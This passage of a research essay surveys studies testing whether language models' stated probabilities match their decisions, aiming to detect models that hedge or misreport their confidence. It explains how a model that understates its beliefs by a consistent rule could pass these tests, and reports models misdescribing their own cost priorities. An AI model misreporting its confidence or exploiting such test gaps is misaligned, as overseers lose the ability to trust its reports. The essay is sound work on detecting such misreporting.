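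The second test checks whether the model's choices move in the right direction as its stated probability rises. If it can only treat or not treat a patient, it should treat at least as often when it states a higher probability of illness as when it states a lower one. If it can instead diagnose illness, diagnose health or defer, it may reasonably defer most often in the middle of the probability range, so the rate of deferral should rise and then fall.

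To handle this, Yamin and colleagues give each action a weight, d_a, equal to how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if they are healthy. The action's expected utility is then a constant plus p × d_a, so a higher probability of illness favours the actions with the largest weights. They prove that the average weight of the model's choices, Σ q_a d_a, never falls as p rises. The proof compares the agent's choices at two beliefs, p and a higher p′. At each belief, the choices the agent makes must be at least as good as the ones it makes at the other belief. Adding the two resulting inequalities cancels C and leaves (p′ − p) × Σ (q_a(p′) − q_a(p)) d_a ≥ 0.

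Suppose a model states a 20%, 50% or 80% probability of illness. In these three groups of cases, it diagnoses illness 0%, 10% and 70% of the time, defers 30%, 70% and 25% of the time, and otherwise diagnoses health. If a diagnosis of illness has a weight of 1, deferral 0.5 and a diagnosis of health 0, the group averages are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.825. The averages rise with the stated probability, so the model passes. In a real test the weights are unknown, so the researchers search for those that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If the average still falls between any two neighbouring groups with the best weights, no utility function can reconcile the choices with the stated probabilities.

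### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases were short descriptions of patients. Two sets came from public data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two came from statistical models, built by a specialist, of fever and crying in children. The researchers used 200 cases per setting and repeated each five times, asking for the probability of the condition in one conversation and for a decision in another. Using separate conversations kept a model from making its decision match the number it had just written.

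No model fully passed the first test. The researchers estimated how much information actions give about the truth beyond what the stated probability gives, and the estimate was reliably above zero in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To find out how much this matters, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error. In the 100-case example, the error would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, or about 17%.

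| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.9% | 6.3% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 30% |
| Average | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That fairly describes the averages, but on heart disease, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the imaginary model in the example. Only eight of the 16 reductions are statistically distinguishable from zero. The two measures also sometimes conflict. By the first, DeepSeek-R1's actions carried more than twice as much extra information about crying as about heart disease, but by the second, including them made the predictions about crying slightly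 worse.

Some of the zeros may not reflect honest reports. A model that always defers passes the first test automatically, since an action that never varies carries no information. Using the same models and the same kind of prompt, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that the models almost always deferred in some settings.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the extra information. Yamin and colleagues adjusted them with isotonic regression, which replaces them with observed frequencies while keeping their order, and repeated the first test. Every combination still failed, and the estimate for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease rose from 0.08 to 0.33. They attribute the failures to a mismatch between the reports and whatever the models use to decide. But isotonic regression also merges neighbouring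 reports into a single value, so it can discard distinctions that the model stated, which may account for part of the rise.

Random variation in the reports could also explain some of the failures. When the models were asked the same question again, their stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. If a model's decisions depend on something steadier than any single report, the decisions will carry information that the report lacks, even if the model tries to report honestly. Averaging several reports before running the test would show how much of the failure remains.

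The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, their choices rose reliably with their stated probabilities. Six more, including all four models on diabetes, were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level but never moved in the wrong direction. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, and by a small margin. Llama on infant crying had the best score of any combination, although its actions there carried a good deal of information that its stated probability left out. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probability closely and still draw on other information.

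Neither test requires the stated probabilities to be consistent with one another. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient being male or female, and a 50% chance of illness if male and 40% if female, it should assign a 45% chance of illness when the patient's sex is unknown. In a version of this check using various patient characteristics, the models were usually much less consistent than a random forest trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

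### A consistent hedge passes both tests

Passing the first test alone doesn't show much. Yamin and colleagues observe that a model that picked its actions and reports at random would pass, because random actions predict nothing. The two tests together are more demanding. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both exactly, some agent of roughly the kind they describe, with the stated probabilities as its beliefs, would produce the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. Without further assumptions about what the model values, no stricter test of these data is possible.

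Even if such an agent could exist, the model may not be one. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass, as long as it did so consistently. Suppose a model says 60% whenever it believes 80%, says 70% whenever it believes 95%, and assigns every other belief its own reduced figure. Different beliefs still get different reports, and the model still acts more often when it states a higher number, so it passes both tests. But a model that answers "60%" whether it believes 40% or 80% fails the first test if its actions follow its beliefs and its beliefs have some accuracy. The tests are therefore better at detecting vagueness than systematic understatement.

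The first test also needs known outcomes. In the 100-case example, an observer who didn't know which cases were true would see only that the model acted on half of them. An overseer can run the test on settled questions, but has to assume that the model reports its confidence the same way on questions that nobody can check.

### Inferring the costs behind a decision

If researchers accept the stated probabilities as beliefs, they can work out what a model seems to value. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* does this for the four medical settings, with separate penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The penalty for deferring is the same whether or not the patient is ill. If the three penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5, the choice with the lowest expected penalty is to diagnose the patient as healthy when the probability of illness is below 12.5%,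 defer when it is between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose illness when it is above 50%.

The researchers assume that a model usually chooses the option with the lowest expected loss but is more likely to err when the expected losses are close. They model the probability of an action as proportional to e^(−expected loss), then find the losses that make the observed decisions most probable. The formula can't distinguish larger losses from more consistent choices, so they interpret only the ratios between losses, such as how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive.

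The researchers also asked the models to state these costs. The table shows how many decisions match the lowest-cost option under three sets of costs: those the model stated, those fitted to its decisions, and those fitted again after the researchers added the model's own probability to the prompt.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, with its own probability in the prompt |
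|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, generally claiming to weigh missed cases more heavily than their decisions implied. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the costs it stated matched none. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. A high match is also easy to achieve if a model nearly always makes the same decision.

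Adding a probability to the prompt changed more than the models' information. They also deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The researchers tried to predict how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions, assuming that its implied penalties stayed the same. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers used penalties fitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75, though part of this increase is to be expected because the penalties were fitted to the same decisions whose results were being predicted. Putting a model's stated confidence into the decision prompt may therefore alter the preferences that the decision is supposed to reveal.

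When the prompt stated the costs, most of the fitted ratios moved towards the requested values, but many stopped short or went too far. The ratio moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Researchers who state payoffs in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model's choices will reflect them.

The main difficulty for research on hedging is that the method attributes any systematic misreporting to the model's values. For example, a model might give equal weight to missing an illness and treating a healthy patient, and so treat patients whenever it believes illness is more than 50% likely. If it hedges by always stating odds that are a quarter of its real odds, it will report a belief of 50% as 20%. An analyst who trusts the reports will see it treat patients whenever it states more than 20%, and will wrongly conclude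 that it considers a missed illness four times as bad as needless treatment.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities would affect their estimates. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports changed the ratios by less than 2%. These checks address random scatter around the model's belief. Averaging would not remove a consistent hedge, because its errors all go in the same direction.

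### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked 16 questions about each case and looked for a single number that could explain all the answers, rather than treating any one answer as the model's belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

In the first domain, the model judged from survey data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of social science experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

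In three of the questions, the model had to give a probability, once as a number, once as a range and once as a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". In another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three ways each. The 20% threshold, for example, might be presented as an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, as a statement that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test, or as a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not.

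Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a belief, z, about each case, which they can't observe but can estimate from its answers. The stated probability varies around z. For each decision, the log-odds that the model says yes are α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and β is positive so that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) is −α/β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, that is a belief of 20%. The model would then say yes about 80% of the time at a belief of one third, and about 16% of the time at a belief of 10%. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes sharper.

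They estimated α and β for each question on one group of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured accuracy mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

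They then gave each case two latent numbers instead of one. If a model used one belief for talking and another for choosing, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference for any model in any domain. This is evidence against a hedge that varies from case to case, at least on these tasks. The test would not detect a model that understated all its beliefs by the same rule, because one number per case would still be enough to predict its answers and choices.

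In the strongest models, the stated probability alone contained most of the information useful for predicting the other answers. Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other 15 answers from the stated probability alone, and then from all the remaining answers together. If the remaining answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement over guessing, which has a concordance of 0.50. The figure was over 90% for the best models but considerably lower for weaker ones, whose stated probabilities are therefore much less informative about how they will act.

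This result shows that the stated probability is informative, but not that it is sincere. Concordance depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if a model halved every probability before stating it. Smolin and Wilder obtained similar results with a measure that depends on the size of the errors, but their formula has a separate threshold fitted to each question, and these thresholds would adjust to the halved probabilities.

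Smolin and Wilder also repeated the first test of Yamin and colleagues, using the latent belief in place of the stated probability. They measured how strongly decisions and outcomes varied together among cases with the same belief, and divided this by how common the event was. The 100-case example would score about 17% on this measure, whereas the most capable models averaged below 5%. But Smolin and Wilder estimated the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, so the belief already included some of the information in that decision. This made the test easier to pass.

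### The same threshold presented in three ways

The fitted thresholds are better evidence about sincerity. Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the latent belief, so they could compare the point at which a model switched to yes with the threshold in its instructions. A model that believed 33% but stated 20% would appear to switch at 20% when it correctly followed an instruction to act at 33%. Of the three models for which they show this comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra switched closest to the instructed thresholds, Qwen3 32B was further away and Gemma 3 4B was furthest.

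The weaker models often needed a higher belief to say yes to a bet than to the same decision with stated costs or a stated threshold. A hedge in the stated probability can't explain this, because all three versions share the same stated probability and a hedge would shift them together. Something about the bets must have made the models more reluctant. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason and take no position on whether the reluctance is irrational. The difference was largely absent in the strongest models.

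A weaker model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a two-to-one bet on it may still have a usable belief. Its stated percentages and its willingness to bet can both rise and fall with the same latent number, even if it uses different rules to convert that number into a percentage and into a bet. In that case, a researcher can rely on the model's ranking of events by likelihood, but can't read a probability from any single choice.

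Smolin and Wilder also tested whether an observer could predict how a model would respond to a new kind of question. They fitted one rule to two of the three versions and used it to predict the third, or fitted it in two domains and predicted decisions in the other. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the version and the domain were new. The weaker models, which treated the versions differently, became much harder to predict.

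None of the study's bets has a threshold above 33%, so they can't detect hedging in which a model reports 60% confidence but acts as if it were 95% confident. The close agreement between GPT-5.6 Terra's reports and its choices therefore doesn't show whether it understates strong confidence that something is true.

The bets do provide some evidence of strong confidence that something is false. A model that refuses to risk one point to win 19 seems to give the event less than a 5% chance. If it had stated 15%, that would be a hedge, because the model would be surer than it admitted that the event would not happen. But because the evidence is a refusal, loss aversion can look like a hedge. A model that weighted losses four times as heavily as gains would need a belief of about 17% to accept the bet, so it could sincerely state 15% and refuse. The versions with stated thresholds and costs help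 distinguish the two explanations, since a hedge should appear in them as well.

The bets may also be a weak test of what a model would do with something at stake. The prompts ask whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, without saying who would gain or lose the points. This is a request for advice, which a model could give by calculation without having a stake in the points.

### When the reasoning differs between answers

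A stated probability and a choice can also disagree because the model reasoned differently before giving each one. Smolin and Wilder measured how much differences in reasoning affect stated probabilities. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

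Experiments that ask for the probability and the choice in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, are difficult to interpret because the model may reach 50% in one conversation and 70% in the other, and act reasonably on both. Asking both questions in the same conversation avoids this problem but lets the model base its choice on the number it just stated.

Smolin and Wilder's second experiment avoids both problems. They had the models write 20 pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked each of the 16 questions separately after an exact copy of each piece. The probability answers and the decisions therefore followed the same reasoning, but the model couldn't see any of its other answers. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when they used answers that followed the same piece of reasoning, though answers that followed a different piece still had some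 predictive value. A study of hedging could use the same design, with bets that risk more than they can win, to check whether a model acts on more confidence than it states after identical reasoning.

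## How stakes, wording and attitudes to risk distort the test

A model may accept a bet that its stated confidence doesn't justify for reasons other than hedging, even if it reasoned identically before both answers. The payoffs may have changed its belief, or it may have misapplied them. It may like or dislike risk. It may also attach no value to imaginary points, so something else must be affecting its choice. Each of these possibilities can make a sincere model look as if it is hedging, or hide real hedging, and each needs its own control.

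### When payoffs change the belief

Offering a bet on whether a student will drop out of university doesn't change how likely the student is to do so, so the payoffs shouldn't change a model's forecast. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested whether they do, and measured changes in the model's belief separately from mistakes in using the payoffs.

The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and turned each into a short description. One described a 27-year-old student who had no scholarship and had passed none of nine courses. The researchers asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers to get a reference belief. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same description with a decision to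 make, and it reported a probability and a choice together.

They used five pairs of costs, ranging from a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative to the reverse, which put the decision threshold at 91%, 83%, 50%, 17% or 9%. They also framed each decision in eight ways. Besides the bet, insurance and intervention described earlier, the model might have to decide whether to buy a contract, whether to take a flat fee or a larger one paid only if the event happened, or whether to sell an asset now or wait for an uncertain higher price. The remaining two framings gave no amounts, only the relative size of two costs or two rewards. Repeating every decision once brought the total to 16,000 prompts for each style of prompting.

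The models were three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with roughly two billion to 12 billion parameters. Their answers varied between attempts, so their probabilities would have changed somewhat even if the payoffs had no effect. The researchers repeated prompts to estimate this noise. If a probability given with a decision has a standard deviation of σ_C, and one given without a decision has a standard deviation of σ_A, chance alone produces an average change, or noise floor, of about √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5). σ_A² is divided by five because the reference belief averages five answers. If both standard deviations are ten percentage points, the noise floor is 8.7 points. If the observed average change were 20 points, √(20² − 8.7²), or 18 points, would remain after accounting for noise.

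When the models answered directly, their beliefs moved by 16 to 24 points more than noise alone would explain. Reasoning step by step did not reliably help. With reasoning or a worked example in the prompt, the range was 10 to 27 points.

Changes of this size could easily make a model appear to be hedging. Suppose a model's answer is 60% when it is asked only for a probability, but its confidence rises to 82% once it sees a bet that risks four points to win one. It accepts the bet, which is the right choice at 82%. A researcher who compared that choice with the original 60% would wrongly conclude that the model had been hedging.

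Asking for a probability alongside the choice helps detect this, though the model may then adjust one answer to fit the other. A researcher can leave the probability out of some prompts and check whether the choices stay the same. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the payoffs, because the reference prompt contained no decision, and any text about a decision might have moved the answer. Comparing the probabilities across the five cost pairs, with the framing held constant, would isolate the effect of the payoffs.

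### When the model misapplies the payoffs

When answering directly, each of the six models made choices that the probability in the same response did not support in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Choosing at random would produce this mismatch half the time. The larger models were barely better than the smaller ones.

Much of the inconsistency seems to arise because the models did not calculate expected values. When prompted to compare expected values step by step, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still did so in 15% to 50% of decisions, with either step-by-step reasoning or a worked example.

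The researchers also tested whether the models could detect a missing cost. In half of the prompts, they replaced the sentence giving one or both costs with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as one stating how many minutes an intervention takes. The model had to identify what was missing or say that it had enough information to decide. Answering directly, the models were right 11% to 43% of the time, below the 50% they would have scored by always saying they had enough information. A model that doesn't detect a missing cost probably makes little use of that cost when it is given.

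Some of the contradictions may reflect risk aversion, because the researchers count every departure from expected value as an error. Comparing the framings can help test this, since a risk-averse model would buy insurance too readily and turn down too many bets, whereas a model that ignored the payoffs would have no reason to err in opposite directions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that each paired a model's own reference belief with the choice that belief implied. They never trained the models on the actual outcomes, because they wanted coherent decisions rather than better forecasts. To see whether the skill would transfer, they excluded five subjects from all training and two of the eight framings from each training run.

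Models contradicted themselves less often on every kind of test prompt when they were fine-tuned to answer directly. For five of the six models, error rates on new subjects were within three percentage points of those on familiar ones, and the sixth made fewer errors on new subjects. The models did worse on new framings, still choosing wrongly 16% to 43% of the time when training had left out a whole class of framing, such as both the bet and the contract.

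Fine-tuning on worked reasoning gave the best decisions overall. Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made mistakes on fewer than 2% of prompts with familiar framings. But on kinds of framing missing from their training, the two larger Qwen models and the middle-sized Gemma did worse than they had before fine-tuning, when they were only prompted to reason.

Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced the excess change in belief to between 2 and 12 points. A new framing raised that excess by at most two points, but a new subject doubled or tripled it. A model that has passed a coherence check on loans therefore needs its beliefs checked again on medical questions and its choices checked again when the wording changes.

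Fine-tuning also taught the models to detect missing costs. When trained to answer directly, the smallest Gemma gave the right label 85% of the time and the others at least 93%. They still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases where both costs were present. The researchers also split the work between two fine-tuned models, one to check whether the costs were present and the other to make the decision. This was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly.

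### Attitudes to risk and loss

A model may understand the payoffs and still not maximise its average winnings. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) showed three older models lists of paired lotteries and asked each model at which row it would switch from choosing the lottery in one column to choosing the lottery in the other. From the answers, they estimated how strongly each model avoided risk, how it weighted probabilities and how heavily it counted losses.

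In their model, a gain of x is worth x^(1 − a) and a loss of the same size is worth −k × x^(1 − a). A positive a means risk aversion, and k is the weight of a loss relative to a gain. On an even bet, the gain and the loss are equal, so x^(1 − a) cancels out. If we ignore any distortion of probabilities, the bet is worth taking only when the probability of winning is above k/(1 + k). The table shows the threshold implied by their estimates, first for a prompt with no persona and then for one that describes a person with randomly chosen demographic features.

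| Respondent | Risk aversion, a | Loss weight, k | Confidence needed for an even bet | Confidence needed with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 1.48 | 60% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 6.32 | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 2.33 | 70% | 73% |
| Human sample | 0.48 | 3.47 | 78% | not applicable |

On these estimates, if Claude 3 Opus had been 80% confident of something, it would have refused an even bet without the persona and accepted the same bet with the persona. A researcher who assumed it was neutral towards risk would have inferred confidence below 50% from the refusal and above 50% from the acceptance. The estimates are rough, however, because the prompts required the model to name a row near which it switched, without explaining, even if it had no real switching point.

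Newer models are closer to risk-neutral in small gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a fixed number of tokens, an imaginary currency, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They estimated the fixed amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. A risk-neutral model chooses by average payoff alone. If it takes the fixed amount when the averages are equal, it switches from the gamble to the fixed amount between nine and ten tokens, which their method records as about 9.5. The estimate was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

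Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more neutral because they calculate expected value and act on the result. They had two other models review the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices in which older and newer models departed from expected value. Most of the older models had also calculated the expected values, usually correctly, but then chose based on details of the story instead. In the GPT family, the share of value-maximising choices whose reasoning never engaged with the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

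Four models became more averse to risk as the stakes rose. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, with equal chances. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral toward risk when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of that value for certainty. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at all stakes.

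These percentages convert directly into errors in inferred confidence. At the largest stakes, Claude Opus 5 was indifferent between about $8.5 million for certain and an equal chance of $5 million or $15 million. An analyst who saw only that indifference and assumed the model was neutral toward risk would infer that it gave the higher prize a 35% chance, since 5 + 0.35 × 10 is 8.5, although the chance stated in the prompt was 50%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the inferred chance would be 26%. With these models, large imaginary stakes would hide confidence that smaller stakes might reveal, even though they may make a test seem more serious.

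If a model's attitude to risk were stable, a researcher could measure it once and correct for it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for this stability in six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to navigate a drone, triage patients and allocate investments. In each task, they reported how risky the situation was and then chose an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers measured a model's attitude to risk by how aggressively it acted at each level of risk it reported.

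Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. How sharply the models reacted to rising risk also varied between tasks, so a correction fitted to one task might not suit another.

Like the method of inferring costs from a model's decisions, this method assumes that the model reports its real beliefs. If the model consistently hedged its reports, the hedging would look like a stable attitude to risk. Gambles with known chances avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to report a belief.

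### Wording and personas

Changes of wording barely affect some of the newest models in simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 37 rewordings of their token gamble and 31 versions with an added irrelevant or uninformative sentence. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens in each set, even excluding the most extreme fifth of the results. It also moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the fixed amounts together or one at a time, which corresponds to about seven percentage points of confidence on a gamble for 20 tokens. Since higher figures mean more variation, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the more stable model.

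Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose between the gamble and the sure option. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. If a program recorded these refusals as declined bets, changing the order of the options would appear to change the model's confidence, so refusals need to be recorded separately.

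Changing the language can have a larger effect. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. In most cases, switching the prompt from English to another language raised the amount, sometimes a hundredfold. A researcher who asks for a probability in one language and offers a bet in another could mistake such a change for a hedge.

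Personas affect some measures of risk attitude and not others. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. When it played one of these people with $10 to invest, it put an average of $5.11 into shares as a woman and $6.33 as a man. But when the researchers estimated its risk attitude from a series of gambles, the loss weight was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men, a difference too small to be meaningful.

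A loss weight of about a half means that Llama counted a loss about half as much as a gain. At that weight, it would accept a one-dollar even bet on something it considered only about 34% likely, if it took probabilities at face value. Unlike loss aversion, this bias can make the model appear to hedge, because it takes bets that its sincere belief doesn't justify. Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models to prefer statements that fitted each persona's attitude. For people described as averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's loss weight rose from 0.32 to 0.55. This was the right direction, but a loss still counted only about half as much as a gain.

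Personas that mention risk directly have much larger effects. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played a simulated race to develop AI, and switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised their rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. The paper treats these personas as instructions about how to play, not as evidence of a stable preference. The effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) described risk attitudes in three different ways, and with each one, models took greater risks when the described appetite for risk was higher.

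Instructions about risk are easy to introduce by accident. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled for 34 times as long when it played a poor person as when it played a rich one. But the researchers had told the poor character to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk, so wealth was not the only difference. Telling a model that it is a careful test-taker, as the RiskEval prompt did, could also change its willingness to answer without changing its confidence. The request for a probability and the offer of a bet should therefore give the model the same role, or no role.

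### Whether imaginary points count as stakes

People tend to become more risk-averse as stakes rise, especially when the payoffs are real rather than hypothetical, according to 2002 experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that Mikaelson and colleagues cite. An economist can pay one group and not another, then compare their choices. A researcher who gives a language model points cannot make this comparison, because it is unclear what paying the model would involve.

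Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to real stakes by telling models that their tokens had consequences. In some prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra GPU cores (processors that run AI models) the model would receive. In others, it determined how strongly the model's future responses would be steered towards being helpful. When the model played for a person, each token was worth $10. The researchers did not carry out any of these consequences or try to convince the models that they would.

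Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to at least one of these consequences, usually by becoming more cautious. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were towards the fixed amount. Kimi K3 changed the most overall. Its switching point fell by 1.42 tokens, on a gamble worth ten on average, when it played for a person's money instead of for itself with no consequence. The models were evidently sensitive to what the tokens represented, but they could have learned this caution from human writing without caring about the outcome.

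An outcome that a model says it prefers may not motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers identified outcomes that models consistently preferred in pairwise comparisons, then offered those outcomes as incentives for better work, but the work did not improve. The models were able to do better or worse, since the quality of their work changed in response to explicit urging, role-play and offers of harmful outcomes. Unlike Eriksson and Hájek's monk, who had no preferences at all, these models ranked outcomes consistently but did not act as if they wanted the ones they ranked highest.

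If points worked like money, changing the units should make little difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this by multiplying all the payoffs in cooperation games by the same factor. This changed one model's cooperation rate by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models' rates moved in different and often opposite directions, and much of the change occurred among amounts too small for a person to care about. According to the paper, this makes it doubtful that the models were simply copying how people respond to higher stakes.

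Larger numbers can also make choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a model's choices fitted some fixed set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt made little difference. But Qwen's score for risky choices was 0.932 when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10, 0.899 when they multiplied them by 100, and 0.802 when they multiplied them by 1,000.

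The number in the prompt is sometimes a poor measure of what the model values. In the scenario about autonomy, Claude Opus 5 preferred making 14 of every 100 decisions without review to a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. If more independence counts as a better outcome, this choice is extremely risk-averse, because the gamble averages 45. But the model explained its choice by describing oversight as a way to catch its errors, and said it did not value independence for its own sake. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not be the real reasons. Even so, a researcher who wants to measure confidence should avoid prizes that a model may have been trained not to seek.

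### The controls on one item

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the student who has passed none of nine courses will drop out, but accepts a bet on dropout that risks 100 points to win 25. That bet is worth taking only if the chance is above 80%. The table compares an honest, risk-neutral model, which would refuse the bet, with models that accept it for four possible reasons. In the last three columns, the stated 60% matches the model's actual confidence.

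| Offer | Honest and neutral, 60% | Hedges, acts on 85% | Enjoys gambling | Swaps the two amounts | Says yes to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 100 to win 25 if the student drops out | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Risk 100 to win 200 if the student stays | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Pay 100 to insure against losing 125 if the student drops out | Decline | Buy | Decline | Decline | Buy |
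| Win a prize if the student drops out, or win it with a 70% chance | 70% chance | Student | 70% chance | 70% chance | Either |
| Risk 100 to win 25 on red, with 60 red balls in 100 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Offering bets on both sides of the question distinguishes hedging from risk-seeking. The bet on the student staying is worth taking only if the chance of dropping out is below two thirds. A model that acts on an 85% chance of dropping out should refuse it. A risk-seeking model should accept both bets, but so would a model that agrees to every offer.

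A taste for risk makes a model more likely to take the first bet but less likely to buy insurance, so offering insurance adds another test. At 60% confidence, the expected loss without insurance is 75 points, so giving up 100 points to avoid it makes sense only for someone who dislikes risk, while taking the first bet makes sense only for someone who likes risk. If a model does both, and also turns down the offers a hedging model should refuse, it is hard to describe it as sincerely 60% confident with a consistent attitude to risk.

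The draw from the urn has the same payoffs as the original bet, but its chances are known, so the model doesn't have to judge a probability. If it accepts at 60 red balls, it has misread the amounts or is risk-seeking, and its bet on the student is no longer evidence of a hedge. The researcher should also offer the draw with 90 red balls, to make sure that the model doesn't refuse every draw. The choice between the student and a 70% chance of the same prize removes the effect of loss aversion, which might lead even a hedging model to refuse the original bet.

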